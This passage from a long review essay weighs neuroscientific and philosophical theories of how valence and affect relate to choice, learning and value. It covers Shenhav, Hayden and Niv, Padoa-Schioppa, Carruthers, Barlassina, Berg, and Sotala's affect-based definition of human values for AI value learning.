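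The results support the idea that people learn what to choose from how outcomes feel. They don't favour Shenhav's stronger claim that only feelings matter, because payments still predicted choices after accounting for feelings. Simulations suggested that errors in estimating feelings could not explain this. Shenhav could reply that the study measured feelings on only one scale, from bad to good, and modelled how past outcomes had felt rather than how people expected their choices to make them feel.

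A sceptic could object that people valued each outcome relative to the box, and that this relative value determined both their ratings and their choices. Parr and colleagues answer that any evaluation that determines how someone feels is an appraisal, and therefore part of the affective response. If so, the disagreement is partly about what counts as affect, and no experiment of this kind could settle it.

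In the other experiment, 94 people did a task that required concentration, for high or low rewards and with high or low penalties for mistakes (Yee, Prater Fahey and colleagues, including Shenhav, 2025, *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*). Higher rewards made the task more pleasant and made people faster but slightly less accurate. Higher penalties made it less pleasant and made people slower but more accurate. People reported about the same motivation when the reward, the penalty or both were high, and less when both were low.

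This fits the affective gradient hypothesis, in which motivation depends on how much better or worse a person could make things feel rather than on how pleasant the situation already is. But the amount of money at stake changed along with the feelings, so a theory based on expected money would make many of the same predictions. People also gave their ratings at the end of the session.

### Wanting without liking

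In all of these studies, people report how good or bad something feels. Research on reward suggests that these reports can miss part of what motivates people, because how much they want a thing can differ from how much they like it.

Researchers measure a rat's wanting by how eagerly it approaches a reward or how hard it works for one, and its liking by movements such as licking its lips. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) reviews experiments in which raising dopamine made rats run faster towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, while blocking dopamine had the opposite effect. Neither reliably changed how much the rats seemed to like the reward. In the 1990s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer fed themselves and would have starved, but they still showed the normal signs of pleasure when the researchers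 put sugar solution in their mouths.

Liking seems to depend on a smaller and more fragile system. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, only a few small "hedonic hotspots" can amplify the pleasure of a sweet taste, which may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Susana Peciña and Berridge found one of these hotspots by injecting an opioid drug into different parts of the nucleus accumbens in rats. Injections across a wide area made the rats eat more, but only injections into a spot of about one cubic millimetre also made them like sugar more.

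In people, the main evidence comes from addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory that drugs can make the dopamine system of vulnerable people lastingly more sensitive, so that they increasingly want the drug without liking it any more than before. In a small 1991 study by Richard Lamb and colleagues, men with a history of opioid addiction could earn an injection by pressing a lever thousands of times. They kept working for a low dose of morphine but not for a placebo, even though they rated the effects of the two no differently.

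The roles of the two chemical systems are less clear in humans. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. Amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, had no robust effect on either. The trial supports a distinction between wanting and liking, but the animal research would suggest that amisulpride, not naltrexone, should reduce wanting.

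Whether the distinction between wanting and liking is a problem for the claim that valence drives choice depends on what a theorist means by valence. Byrnes means a control signal close to wanting, so a person who wants a drug without liking it is not a counterexample to his view. For Carruthers, valence is pleasantness, and the same person could be acting on an urge without a matching valence.

Shenhav's theory depends on the feeling a person expects, not on present wanting or liking. People can be wrong about what they will enjoy, so an addict who gets no pleasure from a drug may still have expected some. Someone who expects no pleasure and takes the drug anyway is harder to explain. Shenhav suggests that such a person may be avoiding the frustration of an unsatisfied craving, or may feel too little dread of the long-term harm. This is plausible, but wanting the drug could itself cause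 the frustration, and then the frustration wouldn't explain the wanting. Rats in the salt experiment also went to a lever associated with salt when all their memories of the salt's taste were unpleasant.

We could test this by asking people how they expect to feel if they take something and if they don't, and then changing their dopamine levels. If their choices changed but their expected feelings did not, expected feeling could not be the only thing driving choice.

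### Choosing without a common currency

Shenhav and the theorists of cold value agree that people choose by evaluating their options, but Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), think people often don't. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers all goods and doesn't depend on what else is available. They accept that the brain can calculate such numbers but doubt that it usually does. Someone choosing between an orange and a car, for example, only needs to know whether they are thirsty or have somewhere to go.

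People often use shortcuts instead. With the priority heuristic, they compare options on the most important feature first, and move on to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. For example, someone choosing between two flats might take the cheaper one if the rents differ by at least £100, and otherwise the one with the shorter commute.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
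| A | £900 | 50 minutes |
| B | £950 | 40 minutes |
| C | £1,000 | 30 minutes |

This person prefers B to A and C to B, because the rents are close and the commutes get shorter. But they prefer A to C, because A is £100 cheaper. No three numbers could represent these preferences, since B's number would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. Hayden and Niv point out that the priority heuristic accounts for several real inconsistencies of this kind.

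Hayden and Niv also discuss a long-debated gamble in which someone tosses a coin until it lands on heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 50 cents to the expected winnings (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4), so the total is infinite, but most people would not pay even $10 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that this is because each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. Hayden and Niv reply that the value of money would have to level off so quickly to match what people will pay that it would give wrong predictions about other choices, and that heuristics fit the data better.

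Preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but set a higher selling price on the second. If people used a stored value for each bet, both methods should give the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

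None of this refutes Shenhav, who also doubts that people need a common currency. Asking for a price may bring the large prize to mind and make the feeling about it more salient. Shenhav proposes that feelings can influence actions directly and in parallel, without the brain first adding them up as in the grant example. But a person can't read email while writing, so the brain has to settle which feelings determine the action. Shenhav leaves open how it does this. Sripada argues that a single scale is by far the most efficient way to handle so many trade-offs and to update them when one good changes.

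### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that people learn directly what to do. In actor-critic learning, one part of the system, the critic, learns to predict how much reward a situation will bring. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings more reward than predicted, and less likely to repeat one that brings less.

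Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the critic initially predicts 2. The third action brings one drop more than predicted, so the actor takes it more often. The critic's prediction then rises towards 3, and the second action goes from neutral to negative because it now brings less than predicted. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights produce the best possible choice every time, but they don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

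People sometimes choose the better of two losing symbols over the worse of two winning ones. The theory of normalised values explains this by rescaling, but people may instead have learned only to pick the first of these symbols and avoid the second.

Sripada replies that such a system still uses a common currency while it is learning. To determine how much to strengthen an action, it has to combine everything the action brought, such as food and safety, into one number. Hayden and Niv partly agree. They say reinforcement learning assumes a common currency for rewards, though not necessarily one that meets economists' standards of consistency. The remaining dispute is whether the brain uses a value at the moment of choice.

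That leaves a smaller role for valence. The feeling an outcome produced could train a person to repeat or avoid an action, as in Parr and colleagues' experiment. The person might later act on that training without any feeling about what will happen.

Sripada also concedes that people who use a heuristic don't choose directly by the value of their options. But they have to pick a heuristic first, and there is evidence that they learn which ones are worth using by weighing accuracy against time and effort. On this view, value helps explain why someone compares rents first, even if it doesn't explain why they prefer flat A to flat C.

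A brain that compares options on a single scale can also make inconsistent choices, which contradict the economic theory that preferences must be consistent. Suppose employers are evenly split between a candidate with a good personality and one with a strong work ethic. If a third candidate much like the first applies, the first loses about half their support and the second loses almost none. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves between the two qualities while the value of each candidate builds up. The second candidate gains value when an employer thinks about work ethic, while the other two gain equally when the employer thinks about personality and so split the wins.

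### The orbitofrontal cortex

The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa is a leading defender of the view that the brain computes economic value. His main evidence comes from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes three kinds of neuron there. One kind encodes the value of each offer, another encodes the value of the chosen offer, and the third encodes which juice the monkey chose. All three kinds respond the same way whatever the alternative is.

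Hayden and Niv read the recordings differently. In an early study, neurons responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, which looks more like a preference than a value. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. With only a few juices in use, neurons that encode which juice is offered could appear by chance to encode its value. Value also correlates with attention, arousal and the vigour of movement. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons respond to two new offers of 0.1 ml of juice together as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had done this.

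The argument had begun by 2015, when Padoa-Schioppa cited neurons that encode value as evidence against the claim that models without a value stage can often predict the same choices as models with one. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) defended the claim in *Response*. If they are right, choices alone can't show whether the brain uses a value stage, and researchers have to intervene in the brain to find out.

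In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys as they chose between juices. A strong current made their choices more erratic. A weaker current, of 50 microamps, changed which juice they preferred, and the direction of the change depended on the range of values on offer. Neurons for different juices are mixed together, so a current excites them all. But if each neuron adapts to its juice's range, the same extra activity represents more value for a juice with a wider range. Suppose 20 spikes represent 10 units of value for one juice and 5 for another. Two extra spikes then add 1 unit to the first and 0.5 to the second, so the monkey should shift towards the first.

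The shifts followed this pattern. In 33 cases, the researchers left the electrode in place and offered the same two juices again over different ranges, and the shift changed as predicted. The current is therefore unlikely to have simply made the monkeys choose their favourite juice. The change is also hard to explain if the neurons only identify juices.

A referee noted in the *Peer Review File* that the ideal experiment would have stimulated only the neurons that encode the value of one option. Padoa-Schioppa nonetheless told WashU Medicine that this circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preference, and probably for choosing a career or a spouse, but evidence from two monkeys choosing between juices can't support that claim.

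Experiments on rats suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex isn't always necessary for choice. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the inner part of this region in rats choosing between foods, and the rats' choices didn't change. Earlier work had found the same for the outer part. The rats in the 2018 study did worse on another task known to depend on the inner part, so the method had worked.

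Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) report in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex mattered when rats had to work out something new. Feeding the rats one of the foods beforehand normally shifted their choices in a direction that depended on how much they liked that food. This relationship disappeared when the region was switched off. The rats also took longer to settle on a preference between foods they hadn't chosen between before. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the region represents how a task is structured, and that animals use this to calculate values they haven't learned directly.

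The monkey and rat results are compatible if well-trained animals can choose without the region but use its signals when it is working. Other areas may also contribute, since *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists several that represent subjective value and affect choice.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether the region combines an option's good and bad points into one value. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave two monkeys choices between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of receiving them. A separate coloured bar showed each feature. Of the 322 neurons recorded, about 10% at any moment encoded both features of the chosen drink together, while 20% to 30% encoded only one. When a monkey looked at the sweetness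 of one drink, neurons responded to how it compared with the other drink's sweetness.

Perkins and Rich conclude that the region compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, as the person choosing a flat compares rent with rent. But the monkeys' choices reflected both features, so they would accept a less sweet drink if they were likely enough to get it. The brain must therefore weigh a difference in sweetness against a difference in probability somewhere. The experiment is evidence against this region giving each drink a single value, but not against a common scale for the differences.

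### Habits, close choices and choices against feeling

Shenhav's claim excludes habits, such as taking the usual turning to work on a day off, and Shenhav lists how far behaviour can continue without affect as an open question. A well-trained rat that chooses normally with its orbitofrontal cortex switched off may be acting partly from habit. Researchers need a way to identify habits that doesn't depend on showing that feeling was absent, because otherwise any evidence against the theory could be dismissed as habit. The usual test is to change the value of the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes too.

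Close choices are hard for every side to explain. If valence drives choice, people should decide quickly and more or less at random between two options that feel almost equally good, but they often take longer. Hayden and Niv describe shoppers who agonise over brands of tuna, although their time is worth more than the money they could save. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that people are bad at comparing time with money. Shenhav's theory suggests another explanation, that the shoppers are avoiding the unpleasant thought of choosing wrongly. If so, people should deliberate less when they know they will never find out which brand was better.

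People sometimes seem to choose against their feelings, as when they give away money they would like to keep. Shenhav says that losing the money feels bad but thinking of others benefiting feels good, and that the stronger and more salient feeling wins. But someone can always find a feeling that fits a choice after it is made. Shenhav's proposed research would help with this problem. Before people choose, researchers would record all the outcomes those people have in mind, how likely each one seems, and how each would feel. If a sense of duty or a promise still predicted people's choices after accounting for all these feelings, affect would not be the only thing that drives choice. Nobody has yet done this thoroughly enough to decide the matter.

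A man who is trying to stay sober orders a whisky. If Shenhav is right, he drinks because the ease he expects is more salient to him than his daughter's disappointment, and picturing her face clearly enough should stop him. If instead his wanting has become independent of how he expects to feel, he could picture her face, expect to feel terrible and get no pleasure from the whisky, and still drink it.

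## Whether valence describes value or issues a command

According to evaluativism, the pleasure of biting into an apple represents the apple as good. According to imperativism, the pleasure is a command to get more. The difference is like that between "The door is closed", which can be true or false, and "Close the door!", which a listener can obey or ignore but can't call false.

When a man orders a whisky for the ease he expects, what he is after depends on whether valence describes value or issues a command. If it describes value, the expected ease makes the whisky seem good, perhaps wrongly, whereas if it issues a command, the expected ease is a demand for a certain experience.

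### What each theory claims

Both theories are about what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant, which is only part of the experience. A backache also has a sensory part, which represents where the damage is. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, have only the sensory part and report pain that doesn't feel bad.

When Carruthers first defended evaluativism in *Valence and Value* (2018), its main rival was the view that pleasantness is simply an intrinsic quality of experience. By 2023, Carruthers saw imperativism as the main rival. Carruthers compares valence with the sense of number. A person can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting, and so can an animal with no concept of number. On this view, valence represents things as more or less good in the same rough way, without requiring a concept of goodness.

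For Carruthers, the goodness that valence represents is adaptive value, meaning what helps an organism and its relatives survive and reproduce. He gets this from a general theory of representation, in which a signal represents whatever it carries information about, provided that this information explains why the signal is useful. A fuel gauge represents the fuel level because drivers find it useful only if it carries information about that level. Similarly, disgust at chicken after a night of vomiting is useful because it carries information about what may be harmful.

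Imperativists disagree about what valence commands. Manolo Martínez holds that the command concerns the world, so an unpleasant backache commands less damage to the back. Barlassina and Hayward (2019) argue in *More of me! Less of me!* that the command concerns the experience itself, a view they call reflexive imperativism. On this view, a pleasant experience commands "more of me" and an unpleasant one commands "less of me".

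They direct the command at the experience itself because people want to be rid of pain, not only of its cause. Barlassina, in *Valence*, gives the example of someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps milk, knowing that their mouth is undamaged. A command to reduce the burning sensation would explain why they drink the milk, but a command to repair the mouth would not. Hunger is another difficulty for Martínez. It seems to command eating whether or not it feels bad, so a command about food can't be what makes it unpleasant.

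### Decisions and learning

Carruthers says a theory of valence should fit its roles in guiding decisions, teaching, and directing perception and attention. Models of decision-making in neuroscience combine the value of each outcome with its likelihood and the effort required. Carruthers thinks this supports evaluativism, because the models compute values rather than the strengths of commands.

Martínez and Barlassina (2026) reply in *The informational profile of valence* that "value" in these models is a technical term for how strongly an agent prefers something. A hungry person might score an apple at 5 and a glass of water at 1, while a thirsty person might score the apple at −1 and the water at 10. The scores predict what each person will choose, but they don't show whether a preference is a description or a command.

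Martínez and Barlassina propose that a signal is probably a description if it carries more information about the world than about what the agent will do next, and probably a command if it carries more about behaviour. They cite a 1976 study by Mower, in which people rated how pleasant different temperatures felt. The ratings carried almost no information about either the temperature of the stimulus or that of the body alone, because they depended on the combination of the two. But such feelings predict well what people will do.

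A simplified case shows how much depends on what counts as a fact about the world. Suppose these four situations are equally common:

| Body | Water | Feeling | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Warm | Pleasant | Stays in |
| Cold | Cold | Unpleasant | Gets out |
| Hot | Warm | Unpleasant | Gets out |
| Hot | Cold | Pleasant | Stays in |

Someone who learns only that the water feels pleasant can't tell whether it is warm or cold. But they can rule out two of the four combinations of body and water temperature, and one of the two behaviours. The feeling halves the possibilities in each case, so it carries equal information about both. By Martínez and Barlassina's proposed test, it would then be both a description and a command.

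Keramati and Gutkin's theory unifies the conditions in "warm water on a cold body or cold water on a hot body", because in both pleasant cases the water brings the body closer to its setpoint. This addresses the objection that the phrase merely lists unrelated conditions, whereas minds tend to represent unified things.

Martínez and Barlassina have a better point about complicated choices, where valence also depends on factors such as a person's risk tolerance and how much they discount the future. A feeling that combines more of these factors is less informative about the apple or the water.

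Both theories can explain the role of valence in learning. If an apple tastes better than expected, an evaluativist can say that the stored value of apples rises, and an imperativist can say that the next apple will bring a stronger command. Carruthers accepts that the imperativist account is consistent with the evidence but considers it unnecessary, since the learner has to store values anyway. Martínez and Barlassina would say that these "values" are themselves commands of different strengths.

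Carruthers also argues from where valence occurs in the brain. Commands should involve areas that plan actions or maintain goals, but valence mostly involves other areas, such as the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "less of this" is neither a plan nor a goal. A marathon runner's exhaustion commands "less of this" even while the runner still intends to finish. The argument from location also depends on the evidence about what these areas do, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the orbitofrontal cortex encodes value at all.

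### Attention to horrible things

Attention is a harder problem for reflexive imperativism. People stare at a gruesome accident and say they couldn't help looking because it was so horrible. If their horror were a command to reduce that same horror, Carruthers argues, they should automatically look away. An evaluativist can explain the staring easily, because bad things are as important to know about as good ones.

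Martínez and Barlassina don't discuss this argument. An imperativist could say that curiosity outweighs the command, but would then have to explain why the scene attracts more attention the worse it is. This is easier to explain on Martínez's version, because reducing a danger in the world often requires watching it closely. The argument therefore counts mainly against versions in which the command is directed at one's own experience.

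### The saint, the dentist and the stroke patient

Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, describes cases in which a feeling seems to have the wrong valence for what it represents. In one, a general and a saint have saved a village, and the villagers are cheering them. Both feel proud, and their pride represents what they did as good. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint finds hers unpleasant because a servant of God should be humble.

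Carruthers replies that the saint's actions seem good to her, but her pride in them seems very bad. Barlassina objects that she should then have mixed feelings, when she feels no pleasure at all. The saint is imaginary, so the claim that she feels no pleasure rests on intuition, and an evaluativist can doubt it.

In another case, a patient sees in a mirror that a dentist has wrecked his teeth, but he has had so much anaesthetic that the sight doesn't bother him. Carruthers distinguishes judging that something is bad from the rough sense of badness that constitutes valence, and the patient has only the judgment. The distinction is reasonable, as is Russell's similar point about the depressed patient and the sunset. But without an independent way to tell when the rough sense of badness is present, evaluativists could use the distinction to dismiss any counterexample.

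Misery is harder to explain as an evaluation when nothing in particular seems bad, for example when someone wakes up miserable. Carruthers suggests that in depression nothing seems good, and that this absence itself seems bad.

Barlassina and Hayward also cite a real patient, a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the areas that process touch. Laser pulses to his left hand caused no sensation of pain, even at 600 millijoules, three times the energy that hurt his right hand. But from 350 millijoules upwards, they gave him a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid and couldn't describe as hot, cold, burning or painful. Barlassina and Hayward interpret the feeling as pure unpleasantness, a command with no description.

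Carruthers points out that their quotation from the case report leaves out an important phrase. The man had located the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder", so he may have felt that something bad was happening in his arm, as an evaluativist would expect.

### Whether only a command can move us

Imperativists' most general argument is that a description can't move anyone by itself. Seeing an apple makes a person reach for it only if they want an apple, but pain seems to make them want it to stop without any further desire. Martínez and Barlassina write that "indicative states do the thinking; imperatival states do the moving." They argue that if the pleasure of coffee merely indicated that the coffee was good, the drinker would need a further motive to take another sip.

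Carruthers agrees that valence moves people indirectly. It affects which option they choose, and the resulting intention moves them to act. It can also strengthen an urge they already have by holding their attention on something, as the philosopher Tom Cochrane has argued.

A command motivates only someone disposed to obey it, just as an evaluation motivates only someone disposed to choose what seems best. A brain that always picks the option with the highest value doesn't need a separate desire for valuable things. As the marathon runner example shows, people can also ignore a command, so imperativists need a decision-making system between feeling and action as much as evaluativists do.

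Rats with damage to part of the amygdala still make the facial movements that indicate pleasure when they taste salt, but they refuse all but very weak salt solutions. Barlassina uses this example against Martínez, since a pleasure that commanded "more salt" should make the rats drink. Barlassina proposes that their pleasure commands more of the taste, but the damage prevents that command from affecting what they do. Martínez could equally say that the damage blocks a command for more salt, and Carruthers that it blocks the effect of an evaluation.

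Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *Loopy regulations*, add that feelings often lead to actions that regulate those same feelings. The pleasure of coffee leads to another sip, which brings more pleasure. They argue that of the theories that explain feelings by their content, only theirs can account for this loop. But an evaluativist can explain the coffee example too. If the coffee seems good, the drinker will have more of it, and more pleasure will follow even if the drinker wasn't aiming for it. Painkillers are better evidence for their view, because the person taking them does aim to change the experience. To explain this, an evaluativist has to say that the pain itself seems bad, as well as the injury.

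Some pleasures don't obviously involve a command for more of anything. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, gives the example of someone pleased to have finished a tedious job, who has no wish to continue it or start another. Carruthers uses the example against philosophers who define pleasure as wanting an experience to continue, but it also challenges imperativists. Barlassina and Hayward could answer that the command is for more of the satisfaction, not more of the job.

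### Whether people act only for their own experiences

Motivational hedonism, the view that people ultimately act only for their own pleasure, follows from two claims that many people might accept separately. One is that valence determines every decision, and the other is that valence is a command to change one's own experience. If both are true, someone who pulls a stranger from a river is ultimately trying to feel good or to avoid feeling bad.

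*Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (Carruthers, 2024) accepts the first claim and rejects the second. On this view, the pleasure a rescuer anticipates is just the way the rescue seems valuable. The rescuer acts because saving the stranger seems good, without needing to think about the feeling that will follow.

Barlassina avoids hedonism by rejecting the first claim. Most of what people do, such as moving their fingers to type, doesn't depend on how anything feels. But if people can act without valence, it is unclear why they evolved to have it. Barlassina and Hayward suggest that it lets complex animals learn what to do when evolution hasn't supplied an answer. An animal with an injured ankle can try different ways of walking and keep whichever hurts least. Barlassina later admitted to still being puzzled about why valence evolved.

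For decisions that do rely on imagination, Barlassina's account comes closer to hedonism. A person choosing between pizza and pasta imagines eating each and picks the more pleasant experience. Carruthers objects that people sometimes die for a cause, although they can't expect to enjoy the result. Barlassina replies that such people often identify so strongly with a group that they can imagine living on through it, and cites research on religious fundamentalists, armed insurgents and tribal warriors. This may explain some martyrs, but it does little to explain why someone would drown trying to save a stranger's child.

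We can separate the two views with an imaginary choice. Suppose the rescuer could instead take a drug that made them falsely believe they had saved the child and feel exactly the same satisfaction. If people choose by imagining how each option would feel, the drug should seem as good as the rescue, or better if the water is cold, since the drug spares them that discomfort. But the drug should seem terrible if they choose by how good the outcome seems, because the child would drown.

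Martínez's version of imperativism doesn't lead to hedonism either, since a feeling could command "less danger to this child". Whether valence is about the world or one's own experience therefore matters more for altruism than whether it describes or commands.

### How a feeling can be mistaken

If valence represents adaptive value, it can be wrong. For example, the pleasure of a calorie-free sweetener represents the drink as nourishing when it isn't. If valence is instead a command, it can't be false, although it can be a bad command to follow.

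Carruthers extends this to desire, which is partly made up of anticipated pleasure or displeasure. He holds that desires, like beliefs, have to fit the world, because they represent how good an option is. Philosophers usually say that a desire moves us to make the world fit it.

However, this standard of correctness comes from evolution, and a person need not share it. A nun may find lasting joy in a life without children and, on reflection, stand by her choice. If that life doesn't help her relatives either, her joy misrepresents the life's adaptive value, but it could still be an excellent guide to what she values. Evaluativism explains how a feeling can be mistaken, but its test for mistakes is the wrong one for someone trying to work out their considered values.

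### Whether valence can go unfelt

Carruthers argues that valence need not be conscious mainly from the case of the daydreaming proof-reader, whose memory of a holiday drew attention because of its valence before the memory became conscious. Carruthers also cites signals from the gut to the brain about sugar and fat, which act as rewards in areas below the cortex without the eater being aware of them.

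*Unconscious emotion* (Winkielman and Berridge, 2004) describes experiments that triggered positive and negative reactions with stimuli people did not consciously perceive. The participants noticed no change in how they felt, but the reactions still altered their preferences and how much they drank. The paper adds that the brain systems behind basic emotional reactions probably evolved before those for conscious awareness. *The case for unfelt feelings* argues that even emotional feelings can be unconscious, so behaviour may be better evidence of them than introspection.

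The best objection is that these cases show an unreported influence on behaviour, which need not be an unfelt pleasure. The participants may have had a feeling too faint or brief to notice. Or the brain may have produced a signal that normally causes pleasure but this time did not. Carruthers can say that a signal with the same content and effects as pleasure should also be called pleasure. But someone who thinks pleasantness is by definition a way of feeling can accept all the experiments and still deny that they show unconscious pleasantness.

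### Berg's claim that learning requires feeling

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, takes the opposite view to Carruthers, arguing that valence is identical to goal-relative prediction error, a measure of whether things are going better or worse relative to a system's goals. A learner needs the direction of its error as well as the size, or it can't tell which way to change. Berg claims that this positive or negative sign is the same as feeling good or bad, so nothing can learn this way without feeling.

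Berg compares identifying valence with signed error to the discovery that heat is molecular motion. Scientists concluded that heat is the motion, rather than something that accompanies it, because one property explained everything that two would. Valence and signed error likewise have the same structure and effects, so Berg thinks anyone who says they are different has to explain why.

As evidence, Berg cites cases in which a change in evaluation changes the feeling. In one experiment, people received the same painful heat and the same dose of an opioid painkiller throughout. When they expected the drug to work, it relieved twice as much pain, and when they expected their pain to get worse, the drug's benefit disappeared. The experiment shows that evaluation affects feeling, which Carruthers also believes, but not that the two are identical.

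One of Berg's own examples is a problem for the thesis. An agent expects a large penalty, receives it, and feels bad. If it expected −10 and got −10, the prediction error is 0 and there is nothing to learn, so by Berg's account it should feel nothing. Berg answers that the outcome still falls short of the agent's goal. That is true, but the gap between outcome and goal differs from the gap between outcome and expectation, and only the second drives learning in the formula Berg cites. If valence is the distance from the goal, a system could have it without learning.

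Wanting and liking raise a similar problem. Berg treats them as two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of experience, but leaves open whether liking a taste involves comparing it with a goal. If it doesn't, at least one kind of pleasure is not goal-relative prediction error.

Berg says that a thermostat feels nothing because it never learns, but that even a simple learning program has minimal experience. If so, training a large neural network would involve feeling on an enormous scale. Berg adds that most of this feeling would be negative, because training works by reducing error.

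That last step confuses two kinds of sign. In training, a single error may raise some of the network's adjustable numbers and lower others. The sign of each change shows which way that number moves, not whether things are going well or badly. A programmer can also describe the same training as increasing a score instead of reducing an error, and every adjustment will be identical. If the feeling depended on the description, it would change from bad to good with no change in the network.

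Berg proposes to test the thesis by finding the internal signals that represent better and worse in an AI system and reversing them. The system's learning and its reports of how it feels should then reverse together, and Berg would count any separation between them as evidence against the thesis. But such reports, like language models' happiness ratings, may only imitate human writing, so a perfect match would show only that the same signals control the system's learning and its reports. In people, Winkielman and Berridge's experiments already seem to separate reports from evaluation. Berg could say that the participants had experiences they couldn't report, but then a mismatch between an AI system's learning and its reports wouldn't refute the thesis either.

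## Defining a person's values by their affect

Feelings can be a good guide to what a person values, but Sotala also makes them part of the definition of values. On this account, human values are concepts that carry a good or bad feeling, such as the warmth many people feel at the idea of freedom. The feeling encodes the brain's value function, its learned estimate of how much reward to expect, and it varies with context.

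Sotala proposed the definition in 2016 for researchers working on value learning, which aims to have an AI system learn what people value and act on it. These researchers had no satisfactory account of what the system should learn. The nearest candidate was a person's preferences.

### What preferences leave out

Economists define a preference as whatever determines which option a person chooses, given the state of the person and of the world. They can therefore model behaviour from observed choices without knowing the reasons for them. People's preferences are often inconsistent, but Sotala thinks this well-known inconsistency is far from the definition's most serious problem.

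Inner conflict can make a person's choices a misleading guide to what they value. In the Less Is More test, a young child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the treats from the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who went only by their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats. Similarly, an addict may consistently take a drug while wishing not to want it.

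Choices also don't show whether people like what they want, or how their preferences will develop. And past choices may give no guidance when the world changes. American law traditionally held that landowners controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes existed, that rule would have made every flight across the continent a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that this seemed right because landowners lost little of what they cared about, while everyone gained a new way to travel. We couldn't reach that judgment if we knew only that landowners preferred unlimited ownership, and not why.

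A defender of preferences could answer some of these objections. If an addict would choose a pill that removes the craving, that choice reveals a preference about preferences. The aeroplane case is harder, and it also shows that Sotala's own definition must include the links between concepts as well as the feelings attached to them. People can't work out how high landownership should extend just from a good feeling about it. They also need to know which other things, such as privacy or a safe harvest, made ownership feel good.

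### Concepts that carry a feeling

Sotala expects concepts to carry value because an agent in an unfamiliar place can't learn about every situation separately, so it helps to group situations that offer similar prospects of reward. Sotala's evidence is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games, many of them about as well as a professional tester. In *Space Invaders*, the program's internal representations of two screens were similar if the screens were likely to lead to similar scores, even when they looked different. Screens that looked alike had dissimilar representations if they were likely to lead to different scores. However, DeepMind trained the program only to score points, while people also need concepts for things that don't matter to them.

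Sotala supports the idea that affect holds the value by citing research that links feelings to behaviour and opinion. High-school students' feelings about mental images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a representative survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it. But people's general worldview also predicted their support, independently of those feelings, so the affect measured in the survey didn't fully explain their opinions.

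According to Sotala, some concepts become intrinsic values, which keep their appeal even if the original reward disappears, while others remain instrumental and lose it once they no longer lead to reward. Someone who first enjoyed music because it meant time with their father may love it long after his death, but would probably stop caring about a bus timetable after moving away. Sotala gives no rule for which concepts become intrinsic. A rule would help, because ordinary prediction-error learning doesn't explain how some values last when the reward stops, since any learned value would then fade.

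Wanting and liking can occur separately, so pleasant and unpleasant feelings may not make up the whole value function. Sotala nevertheless focuses on liking, because the values that matter most seem closer to what people enjoy than to compulsions they would rather not have. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture. It may be a good one, but it is based on an intuition about which values are important, not on evidence about how the brain stores value.

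### Moral intuitions

Many of the things people care about most are moral. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model, in which moral judgments generally come from quick, automatic evaluations, though moral judgment can look more like reasoning than feeling.

Haidt begins with a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Most people immediately say that this was wrong, but the reasons they give often don't fit the story. They may mention birth defects and have to be reminded about the contraception. Haidt concludes that people usually construct their moral reasoning after they have reached a judgment.

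On Sotala's account, the concept of incest carries a strongly negative feeling, which produces the judgment that incest is wrong. The feeling might come from the Westermarck effect, a hypothesised tendency for people who grow up together to be repelled by the idea of sex with each other. That would explain why people are averse to incest in their own families. It would also explain why they condemn incest between siblings they don't know, but only if the aversion has spread from "my sibling and me" to siblings in general.

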